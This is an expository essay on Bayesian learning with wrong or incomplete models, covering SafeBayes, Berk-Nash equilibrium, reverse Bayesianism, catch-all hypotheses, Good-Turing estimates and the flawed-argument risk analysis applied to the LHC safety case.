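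A coin example shows why a wrong model can have this effect. Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, a 20 percent chance of heads and an 80 percent chance. If the true chance is 80 percent, the probability that the wrong hypothesis is ahead after 50 tosses is about 1 in 2 million. If the true chance is 60 percent, the 80 percent hypothesis is still closer, but the probability that the 20 percent hypothesis is ahead rises to about 6 percent. With thousands of hypotheses, the chance that some bad one is ahead can be much larger.

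The regression agent also does well by the standard that conditioning uses, which is the probability given to the observed data. Its prediction blends many curves, and the blend can give the observed points higher probabilities than any single curve does. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that this unusually good fit makes the agent's squared errors so large. An agent that judged itself by this standard would think it was learning well.

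Their repair is to make the agent learn more slowly. Ordinary conditioning multiplies the starting probability of a hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the data. The repaired rule first raises the likelihood to a power *η* (eta), called the learning rate:

new probability ∝ starting probability × likelihood^*η*.

When *η* = 1, this is ordinary conditioning, and when *η* = 0, the agent never learns. Suppose a clerk records each coin toss twice, and the agent treats the copies as separate tosses. Each likelihood is then the square of what it should be, and setting *η* = ½ corrects this exactly. Without the correction, the agent's 95 percent intervals would contain the coin's true bias only about 83 percent of the time in a large sample.

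The right value of *η* is usually unknown. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, estimates it by going through the data in order for each of several values. At every step, it measures how well a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs would predict the next point, and it then picks the value with the smallest total loss. Because it scores hypotheses individually, a blend can't lower the loss by fitting the data better than any of its members does. In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and the predictions became good again. Ordinary Bayesian methods for choosing *η* favoured values near one and didn't help.

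Grünwald and van Ommen showed the failure by simulation, using an example they admit was "evilly chosen", and they say that whether such failures happen with real data needs further study. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that a similar failure can last forever in a more artificial problem. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) had extended Berk's result to much larger models, but Grünwald and van Ommen point out that such theorems need stronger conditions when the model is wrong than when it is right.

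Slower learning also has limits. Jewson notes that no single learning rate can, in general, give the right uncertainty for every quantity in a model. A lower rate also adds no new hypotheses. In the original coin example, *η* = ½ would only reduce the odds in favour of a false hypothesis from 640 million to one to about 25,000 to one.

### When an agent's actions decide what it sees

A wrong belief can lead an agent to choose an action that doesn't reveal the error. For example, a firm that sets a price based on a wrong belief about demand learns how many people buy at that price, but little about what would happen at other prices. This problem doesn't arise with coin tosses, because their outcomes don't depend on what anyone believes about the coin.

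Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced a concept for situations like this. An action and a belief form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

- The action is the best one available, given the belief.
- The belief gives probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data that this action produces.

The name "Berk-Nash equilibrium" combines Berk's theorem with John Nash's idea of equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. With several agents, each must meet both conditions. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if an agent's actions settle down, they settle on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

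In one of their examples, a buyer doesn't realise that a higher price attracts better goods. Suppose a used-car market has equal numbers of poor, middling and good cars. Their owners will accept no less than $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000 respectively, and the cars are worth $3,000, $7,000 and $11,000 to the buyer. The buyer learns what a car is worth only after buying it.

| Price offered | Chance of a sale | Average worth of cars bought | True average gain per offer |
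|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1/3 | $3,000 | $333 |
| $4,000 | 2/3 | $5,000 | $667 |
| $6,000 | 1 | $7,000 | $1,000 |

The buyer knows how often sellers accept each price but thinks price is unrelated to quality. Suppose he starts at $6,000, which is the best price, and finds that the cars are worth $7,000 on average. He reasons that at $4,000 he would get similar cars two thirds of the time, for an average gain of $2,000 instead of $1,000. So he lowers his offer, and the owners of good cars stop selling to him. As the average value of his cars falls towards $5,000, he calculates that offering $2,000 would be better still. At that price he buys only poor cars worth $3,000, and he concludes that any higher offer would lose money.

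This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and the buyer earns a third of what he could. At $2,000, his model exactly predicts both the share of sellers who accept and what the cars are worth, so however many more he buys at that price, the results will match his predictions. He also has no reason to experiment, because his model predicts that if he offered more, he would only pay more for the same cars.

An agent can also reach a perfect fit by making a second error that compensates for the first. Esponda and Pouzo describe an overconfident worker whose average output is (ability + effort) × return. Suppose her true ability and the true return are both 1, but she is sure that her ability is 2 and wants to learn the return. If her payoff is her output minus half the square of her effort, the best effort equals the return, so she should choose 1. In equilibrium, she chooses about 0.62 and produces about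 1.62 on average. She concludes that the return is about 0.62, since (2 + 0.62) × 0.62 is also about 1.62. She works too little because she underestimates the return, but her average output is exactly what she expects.

With other wrong models, the agent never settles on one action. In an example by the economist Yaw Nyarko, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10 and sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one. It assumes that sales fall along a straight line as the price rises, but the lines it considers do not include the true one. When it charges the low price, its best-fitting line predicts that 10 units would sell at the high price, for revenue of 100 instead of 68. It raises the price, sells 2 units, and revises its line, which makes the low price look better. Esponda and Pouzo calculate that in the long run it charges the high price one time in 36 and never gives that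 price up permanently.

The firm can at least notice that its prices keep changing. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) advises firms that use a related learning method to check whether their candidate models disagree about the best price, and which model the evidence at each price would favour. If each price produces evidence for changing it, the firm should expect its prices to keep moving however much data it collects. But constant switching doesn't prove that a model is wrong. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) shows that cycles can persist even when the model includes the truth, though only for true values to which the agent gave a total probability of zero.

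The initial error can be small. Esponda and Pouzo present a result by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii about someone learning her own ability. Suppose she pays for tests and spends less on each one as she becomes surer of the answer. She believes that anyone has a 30 percent chance of passing by luck, but the true figure is 31 percent. On an expensive test, low ability adds 10 percentage points to her chance of passing and high ability adds 20. If her ability is low, she passes 41 percent of the time. She expects 40 percent for low ability and 50 percent for high, so the results correctly favour low ability.

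On a cheap test, low ability adds only 1 percentage point to her chance of passing, and high ability adds 2. She now passes 32 percent of the time, while her model predicts 31 percent for low ability and 32 for high, so the results favour high ability. She switches to cheap tests whenever she is nearly certain of her ability, and their results push her away from believing it is low and keep her believing it is high. In the long run she becomes certain that her ability is high, whatever the truth is. Frick and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily small error can have this effect.

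### Evidence that a wrong model makes irrelevant

The car buyer came across evidence against his model, which assumes that price has nothing to do with quality. The average worth of his purchases fell each time he lowered his offer, which could hardly have happened if the model were true. But someone who believes the model has no reason to record the price he paid for each car. According to his model, he only needs to count how many cars turned out to be worth each amount, and he can fit any count by adjusting his estimate of how common each kind of car is.

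*Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) studies when people in this position notice that their model is wrong. In a 2018 version, they argue that people direct their attention according to their mistaken model, and ignore or discard whatever it treats as unimportant. They offer this as an answer to a common objection to theories in which people hold mistaken beliefs, which is that people should see their mistake after enough observations they had thought unlikely.

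An error is then stable if the evidence against it lies only in data the person ignores, but the person can notice it if data they consider relevant also conflict with it. The agent with the coin can notice its error because it needs the number of heads to condition, and that number is enough to show that something is wrong. If the coin had instead produced 60 heads followed by 40 tails, an agent that recorded only the totals would have lost the order of the flips, which was the evidence against its assumptions. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues apply their framework both to general biases, such as failing to foresee one's own impatience, and to particular misconceptions, such as a firm's false belief about what customers want.

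This gives agents a reason to keep records they can't see a use for, though no record would help the home insurer until its mechanism had acted.

### Which wrong models last

An agent that knows its model may be wrong can compare it with rivals. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, asks which wrong models survive when the agent switches as soon as a rival fits the data better by more than a set ratio. If half the coin's tosses are heads, the likelihood ratio favoring a model with a 50 percent chance of heads over the 60 percent hypothesis grows by a factor of e^0.0204 per toss on average. An agent that switches at 100 to one would do so after about 226 tosses. A higher threshold would delay the switch but not prevent it.

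The car buyer's model can survive because it fits perfectly at $2,000, so no rival can fit better. Ba calls a model globally robust if it can persist against every possible competitor, and locally robust if it can persist against every competitor that differs from it only slightly. She shows that a model's Berk-Nash equilibria determine whether it has either property. So an agent that is willing to change its mind can still keep the wrong model, even when it is considering the correct one as an alternative.

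The insurer's fifty quiet years are certain under the model without the mechanism but only 60 percent likely under a model that includes it, so the record favours the wrong model by about 1.7 to one. An insurer that switched models only on strong evidence would keep the wrong model at least until the mechanism acted.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, conditioning can still lead an agent to one of them. In Jin's main example, a worker could explain her unsuccessful career by having no ability, whatever her circumstances, or by having a particular level of ability that her circumstances exactly cancel out. The first explanation requires one coincidence and the second requires two, so many more combinations of ability and circumstances near the first come close to fitting the data. The worker ends up blaming herself, even if the second explanation is true. Jin also finds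 that an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which explanation the agent settles on.

Competition between agents may not remove the wrong models that reflection misses, because it favors models that lead to good actions, and accurate models don't always do so. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) consider generations of agents who learn from the previous generation's data, and models spread if they lead to actions with better results. A wrong model can then persist even when another model fits the data better, if the other model leads to worse actions. For example, a villager who thinks that all wild mushrooms are deadly is wrong but safe. A newcomer's theory that only the red ones are deadly might fit the village's experience better and still lead people to eat a deadly white one.

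Having a wrong model can even be an advantage in dealing with others. He and Libgober (2025), in *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability*, analyse a game in which two players take turns either to continue, which increases what they can earn, or to stop. Two players with a correct model stop immediately and earn little, while players who reason more coarsely continue almost to the end. Correct reasoners exploit coarse ones when they meet, but they earn so little from each other that coarse reasoners can make up more than half of a stable population if continuing raises earnings enough.

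An error also can't put a firm at a competitive disadvantage before its consequences arrive. An insurer that held extra capital against the hidden mechanism would earn less in every quiet year than rivals that ignored it.

An agent can instead try to protect itself without knowing what its model lacks. Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* describes an agent that fears the true model is missing from its set and therefore acts more cautiously. Its fear grows when its models explain the evidence badly and fades when they explain it well, so it can alternate between caution and confidence. Such an insurer would be best prepared for the mechanism its models lack at the start. After fifty quiet years it would be less afraid, although its yearly chance of ruin would be the same.

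## Possibilities the agent has never thought of

An insurer that fears its models are incomplete might try to list everything that could happen to it. Savage's theory of rational choice assumes that such a list exists. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he describes a man making an omelette who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The man can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With two states of the world (the egg is good or rotten) and three acts, there are six outcomes. Once he has a probability for each state and a value for each outcome, he can work out which act is best.

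Savage thought it would be ridiculous to try to foresee every contingency, even when planning a picnic or playing chess. He intended his decision theory for small worlds, simplified descriptions of a decision in which someone can list every relevant state. The economist Ken Binmore and others use the term "large world" for a situation in which nobody can make such a list. An egg that looks and smells fresh may carry salmonella, but a cook who has never heard of salmonella won't consider that possibility, and his list of two states, good and rotten, will look complete to him.

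### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists usually represent knowledge with a set Ω of all possible states of the world. An event E is a set of states, and K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has occurred. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether such a model can include an agent who is unaware of something, meaning the agent neither knows it nor knows that they don't know it. They borrow an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who was planning a house and did not foresee that city regulations might stop him from putting the driveway where he wanted. Hart neither knew about the regulations nor knew that he didn't know about them.

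Let U(E) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, let ¬ mean "not", and let ∅ be the empty set. Dekel and colleagues propose three conditions:

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). Someone who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that they don't know it.
- KU introspection: KU(E) = ∅. Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of E in particular.
- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ UU(E). Someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

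These conditions allow Hart to know that he has probably overlooked something, but not to know that it is the driveway regulations.

Standard models also assume necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent always knows anything that is true in every state. The proof that this leaves no room for unawareness is short:

1. Suppose Hart is unaware of the regulations. By AU introspection, he is unaware of being unaware of them.
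2. By plausibility, he therefore doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of them.
3. By KU introspection, there is no state in which Hart knows that he is unaware of the regulations. So "Hart doesn't know that he is unaware of them" is true in every state.
4. By necessitation, Hart knows this. That contradicts step 2, so he can't have been unaware of the regulations.

In symbols, U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅. Modellers can avoid the contradiction by giving up necessitation. But if they still assume that an agent who knows a claim also knows whatever follows from it, then an agent who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing.

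The problem arises because the states are both the modeller's list of ways the world might be and the agent's. A modeller who includes the driveway regulations in Ω in effect makes Hart aware of them. Dekel and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption that every claim is either true or false in every state. In the states Hart has in mind, claims about the regulations would be neither. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several sets of states with richer and poorer vocabularies, so that an agent unaware of the regulations reasons with a set that can't describe them. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) keeps a single set of states and revises necessitation instead.

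Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the proof needs the three conditions to hold in every state, including states that are in the model only to represent what the agent can't rule out. They construct a standard model in which the conditions hold in the state that matters and the agent is unaware of something there. But they also prove a new result whose assumptions need to hold in only one state. Suppose that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both. A standard model treats E as the same event as "E and a tautology", so someone aware of E is aware of the tautology. The tautology is the negation of a contradiction, so that person is also aware of the contradiction. For any event F, the contradiction is the same event as "the contradiction and F", so that person is aware of F too.

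Fritz and Lederman think the assumption about "and" is wrong for some kinds of awareness. They distinguish paying attention to something from having the concepts needed to think about it. An actuary who read about a mechanism years ago and has forgotten it still has the concepts, so a checklist might remind her of it, but it won't help with a mechanism that nobody has ever conceived of.

The theorem is about models, not people, who plainly do overlook things. It means that any proof about how well agents learn leaves out agents with unknown unknowns if it relies on a standard model of this kind.

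### Revising when a new possibility appears

Conditioning can't introduce a new possibility, since it only removes or reweights old ones. Columbus could plan for drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a continent he had never thought of. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model how an agent's list of states can grow. They define a state by the consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9. If the agent instead discovers a third act, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two.

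Karni and Vierø's rule for revising probabilities keeps the ratios among the old possibilities when an agent discovers a new one. Suppose a home insurer's actuaries think there is a 60 percent chance that next year's largest claim will come from a fire, 30 percent from a storm and 10 percent from a burst pipe. They then learn about sinkholes and give them 20 percent. The rule lowers the old probabilities proportionally, to 48, 24 and 8 percent. If the actuaries later rule out sinkholes, conditioning brings back the original 60, 30 and 10, which is why Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism. Keeping the ratios fixed doesn't determine how much probability the actuaries should give sinkholes.

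The rule also covers links that people had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the water and the disease, but had no idea that the water could help spread the disease.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rational agents needn't keep the old ratios between probabilities when they become aware of a new possibility. In one of their examples, someone sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had told him she would be working late. Suppose he thinks an affair is four times as likely as an innocent friendship. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He hadn't thought of this, and it explains the lie without an affair,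 so he might reasonably decide that an affair and an innocent friendship are about equally likely. Under reverse Bayesianism, the ratio would stay at four to one.

A new distinction can have the same effect without adding any outcomes. A filmgoer wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy realises that its language could be simple or difficult. She associates simple language with thrillers and thinks the cinema's owner likes simple films, so a thriller now seems more likely.

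Defenders can reply that each example involves two steps. First the agent's awareness grows and the ratios stay the same, and then ordinary learning changes them. Steele and Stefánsson consider this artificial, because it is hard to explain what prompts the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but argues that theorists cannot defend any rule for extending beliefs to new possibilities until they have an account of how agents revise the possibilities they consider. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the original model so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old states.

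According to Schipper (2025), an agent who has even slight doubts about its original probabilities may depart from the rule and switch to a different set when it becomes aware of something new. This fits the insurer well, because actuaries who discover that they overlooked a ruinous mechanism have reason to doubt their own thoroughness and to recheck the figures for fire and storms too.

### Reserving probability for everything else

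An agent could instead set aside some probability from the start for whatever it hasn't thought of. It would assign this probability to a catch-all hypothesis, which is that none of the stated hypotheses is true. A well-known experiment with lists of car faults found that people tend to give this hypothesis too little probability. Using the catch-all becomes difficult when evidence arrives.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, imagine a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1 percent chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful and a 20 percent chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive, which multiplies the odds that the kitchen is careless by 20⁵, or 3.2 million. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. If she had given this a 1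 percent probability at the start and divided the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, she would now be about 98 percent sure that the strips were contaminated.

Until she thinks of the possibility that the strips are bad, it is part of the catch-all. To condition on the five results, she needs to know how probable those results are if the catch-all is true. That probability is an average over all the hypotheses she hasn't thought of, weighted by how probable each one is, and she can't list the hypotheses or assign the weights. Five positives would be certain if the strips were contaminated and impossible if they were faulty and never reacted.

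The missing figure can greatly change what she should believe. Suppose she starts with a probability of 45 percent for each kitchen hypothesis and 10 percent for the catch-all. If five positives are impossible under the catch-all, she should be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. If five positives are certain under the catch-all, she should give a careless kitchen a probability of about 0.14 percent. In both cases, a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times more likely than a careful one. An agent can therefore know which of its hypotheses is best supported without knowing whether any of them is probable.

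For this reason, the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 not to give the catch-all a number. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop his idea into "open-minded Bayesianism". Their "vocal" agent uses symbols for the catch-all's probability and likelihood and carries them through every calculation. Their "silent" agent avoids the symbols by stating all its probabilities on the assumption that one of the explicit hypotheses is true. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, both agents add it and keep the ratios among the probabilities of the old ones.

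The philosopher John Earman had described new theories as being "shaven off" the catch-all, but he worried that this leaves less and less probability for later theories. If the catch-all starts at 10 percent and each new theory takes half of what is left, the fifth theory gets about 0.3 percent, however good it is. Wenmackers and Romeijn think their version escapes this objection because the catch-all has no definite probability to use up. Sterkenburg and de Heide reply in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) that it is then unclear whether the catch-all limits how much probability a new theory can receive.

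They also prove that open-minded agents can lose one of the main benefits of Bayesian learning. An ordinary Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth is certain to end up predicting as well as the true hypothesis does. An open-minded agent may not, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis, because others can keep proposing false ones designed to fit the data so far. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed 20 times, and somebody proposes that it was bound to produce that sequence and will land heads from now on. This hypothesis gives the sequence a probability of one, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives it about one in a million. The next tail refutes the false hypothesis, but somebody can then propose another that fits the longer sequence.

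Sterkenburg and de Heide repair this by giving a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old evidence. Their agent approaches the truth once somebody has proposed it, but it learns more slowly in cases like the food inspector's. If she assigns a 1 percent probability to contaminated strips after the five positive tests, those tests can't raise it, even though they made her suspect the strips. She would need about five more positives to become 97 percent sure that the strips are contaminated.

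*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes starting with every reasonable hypothesis and giving each a probability of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Spelling out 20 random coin tosses takes about 20 bits, so a hypothesis that does this has a starting probability lower by a factor of about a million, which cancels its advantage in fitting the data. But no program can calculate K for every hypothesis, and people can only reason explicitly with hypotheses that someone has formulated. Sterkenburg and de Heide hold that no Bayesian agent can include every possible truth at the start, even in theory.

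Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that an agent can understand "every other way the world might be", since that would require some grasp of the complete set of possibilities. They recommend a more modest "subjective catch-all", which covers only what the agent suspects it may have left out. Their main example is spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Suppose a policymaker expects a benefit of 10 from the outcomes she can list, but gives a 5 percent chance to an unforeseen side effect, whose value she guesses at −300. The overall expectation is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5, so she should reject the plan, even though it looks good on the outcomes she can list. They suggest basing such judgments on experience, since people can learn that new technologies and very complex decisions tend to bring surprises.

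### When actions keep surprises away

The car buyer who thought price was unrelated to quality stopped making the offers that could have corrected him. *Unintended Consequences*, by Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, examines the same problem for agents with beliefs about cause and effect. In a steady state, which resembles a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent takes the best action given its beliefs, and the results never change those beliefs. But these agents also have other beliefs to fall back on if they see something their current model rules out.

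In one example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a payoff of −2 from the snakes if he does nothing, and −1 if the bounty gets rid of them. But his model leaves out the possibility that people will breed cobras for the money. They do, many snakes escape, and the actual payoff is −5. The governor can't explain the extra snakes, so he abandons his model, adopts the correct one and withdraws the bounty.

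The other example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise. They expect a payoff of 9 if they perform the ritual and 0 if they don't. The sun rises each morning, as they predicted, so they remain in a steady state with a false belief, and only skipping the ritual would show them their mistake.

The governor learns the truth because following his false model leads him to take the action that exposes the error, whereas the tribe's false model leads them to avoid that action. The home insurer's policies will eventually expose its mistake too, but the governor, unlike the insurer, survives to use what he learns.

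*Unintended Consequences* also gives a formula for the agent that suspects its models are incomplete. If *ξ*(*a*) is its estimate of the chance that action *a* brings a result it can't explain, and *v*\* is the value it puts on such a surprise, the action is worth

*ξ*(*a*) × *v*\* + (1 − *ξ*(*a*)) × (the value expected if there is no surprise).

Suppose a familiar action is worth 90 and can't surprise the agent. An unfamiliar action has a 10 percent chance of a surprise and is worth 60 without one. If the agent values a surprise at 500, the unfamiliar action is worth 54 + 50 = 104, so the agent tries it. If the agent values a surprise at −100, the unfamiliar action is worth 54 − 10 = 44, so the agent chooses the familiar one. The same formula can represent both curiosity and caution. Karni and Vierø (2014) showed earlier how an agent's choices could reveal such estimates, including the value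 it places on consequences it can't describe. But neither model gives the agent a way to check whether its estimates are right. To do that, it would need some record of how often people have been surprised.

### Theories that scientists failed to conceive

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford points out that scientists often defend a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have considered. He argues from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that fitted the evidence of their time as well as the ones they held, and that later scientists accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

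Stanford's main cases come from the study of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never really considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both had developed from the same inherited material. August Weismann later thought that this material divides up as an embryo grows, leaving each kind of cell with only the part it needs. He did not consider that every cell might keep all of the material and use only some of it.

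An older argument, the pessimistic induction, holds that today's successful theories are probably false because so many successful theories of the past turned out to be false. Stanford instead reasons from the track record of theorists. If capable scientists have regularly overlooked serious alternatives, today's scientists are probably overlooking some too.

Michael Devitt objects that scientific methods and instruments have improved so much that past failures are a poor guide to present ones. Ludwig Fahrbach adds that about 80 percent of scientific work dates from after 1950, and that the most successful theories have been stable since then. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may have made modern scientists more conservative, and so less likely to explore unusual alternatives. Anjan Chakravartty also objects that even if scientists failed to foresee the theories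 that replaced theirs, parts of the old theories may have survived, and people can reasonably believe the parts responsible for a theory's success.

Stanford's cases are convincing evidence that able people can miss important alternatives for decades. They don't show how often this happens, because he chose them for their interest rather than at random, and because historians can only count the alternatives that somebody eventually thought of. Some overlooked theories are also harmless. Engineers who knew only Newton's physics built safe bridges, because relativity makes almost exactly the same predictions about bridges. Overlooking a theory is dangerous when the theory fits the same past evidence as the accepted one but makes different predictions about something that could ruin the agent.

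### Counting surprises

In some settings an agent can estimate how often it will meet something new. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose the home insurer has had 200 large claims in 50 years, and 10 of them had causes that appear only once in its records. Dividing 10 by 200 gives an estimated 5 percent chance that the next large claim will have a cause the insurer has never seen. At four large claims a year, that is one new cause about every five years.

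This estimate gives the insurer a reason to hold a reserve for unlisted causes without having to name them. That is consistent with KU introspection, which allows an agent to know that there are possibilities it is unaware of, but not which ones they are. The estimate depends on the assumption that future claims will come from the same mixture of causes as past ones, and new building materials or a changing climate could change that mixture.

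It also estimates only how often surprises occur, not how large they are. A mechanism with a 1 percent yearly chance of ruining the firm would produce only about one large claim in 400. The insurer could be right that one large claim in 20 will have a new cause and still hold too small a reserve, because it based the reserve on past claims with new causes, none of which was large enough to bankrupt it.

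## Estimating the chance of catastrophe with a model that may be wrong

At four large claims a year, the insurer would notice within a few decades if its estimate that one in 20 will have a new cause were badly wrong. It can't check an estimate that its yearly chance of ruin is one in a million this way. If an event doesn't happen in *n* independent trials, we can conclude with the usual 95 percent confidence only that its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. Even a thousand years without ruin would show only that the yearly chance is below about 0.3 percent, which is 3,000 times the insurer's figure.

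People get some tiny probabilities right. Lottery organisers know each ticket's chance of winning because they designed the draw to make all combinations equally likely, and they sell enough tickets to find out if they were wrong. Someone estimating the chance of a catastrophe usually has neither advantage and has to rely on a theoretical argument, which may contain a mistake.

### When the argument may be flawed

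An expert who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated what the risk would be if the argument behind the calculation were sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much difference this can make. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to one that the argument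 had been flawed.

The correction matters only when the stated risk is very small. With the same two figures, a stated risk of 10 percent would become 9.99 percent. But an argument that a catastrophe is impossible, so that P(X | A) is zero, would still leave a risk of one in a million.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though they know that a mistake can be fatal.

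An argument can be wrong in its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. If an argument's theory is 99.9 percent likely to be adequate, its model 99 percent and its calculations 99.9 percent, the argument has about a 1.2 percent chance of failing.

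P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, is the harder number to estimate, and it depends on what counts as a flaw. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, but most came from rounding or copying and would rarely turn a safe experiment into a dangerous one. Counting such errors as flaws raises P(not A) and lowers P(X | not A), so multiplying a rate that includes trivial errors by the risk from fatal ones would exaggerate the danger. Even with a strict definition, P(X | not A) is hard to estimate because it is an average over all the ways the argument could fail, including ways nobody has thought of. The catch-all hypothesis raises the same difficulty.

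If the stated risk is moderate, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the other 10 percent still brings the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

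### The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists had to make arguments of this kind when critics worried that particle colliders might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole, a change in the vacuum that would spread at the speed of light, or a clump of "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself.

One influential analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. Its argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the stated risk.

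Physicists had argued that the collider was safe because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the stars we can see. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be living on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless. But by then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

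The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano built a stronger case that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would not produce dangerous black holes. They argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If it lost its charge, it would either grow too slowly to matter or be of a kind that would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If each of the three arguments had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Their failures may not be independent, though, because all three arguments rely on some of the same physics.

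Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. The article objects that the chance of such a figure being wrong is far greater than the figure itself.

Ord and colleagues instead asked what the unknown numbers would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If only one safety argument in 10,000 as good as this one has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster if this one was flawed had to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and they wanted people from outside physics to help with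 the assessment. They stressed that their numbers were only illustrations.

A physicist could reply that 0.15 percent, or about one in 700, is too high. Most experiments are harmless even when nobody has proved it, and few people who had never seen the safety argument would give a new experiment that much chance of destroying the planet. This reply seems reasonable, but it requires an estimate of how dangerous unprecedented experiments are, and there is no record from which to make one. The formula shows that the calculated risk was too low to use as the overall risk, but not that the overall risk was unacceptable.

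CERN also had the safety documents reviewed by people outside the group that wrote them. The *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, from CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, names a panel of five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. Such a review makes an undetected calculation error less likely, but it protects less against a mistake in physics that both the reviewers and the original group accept.

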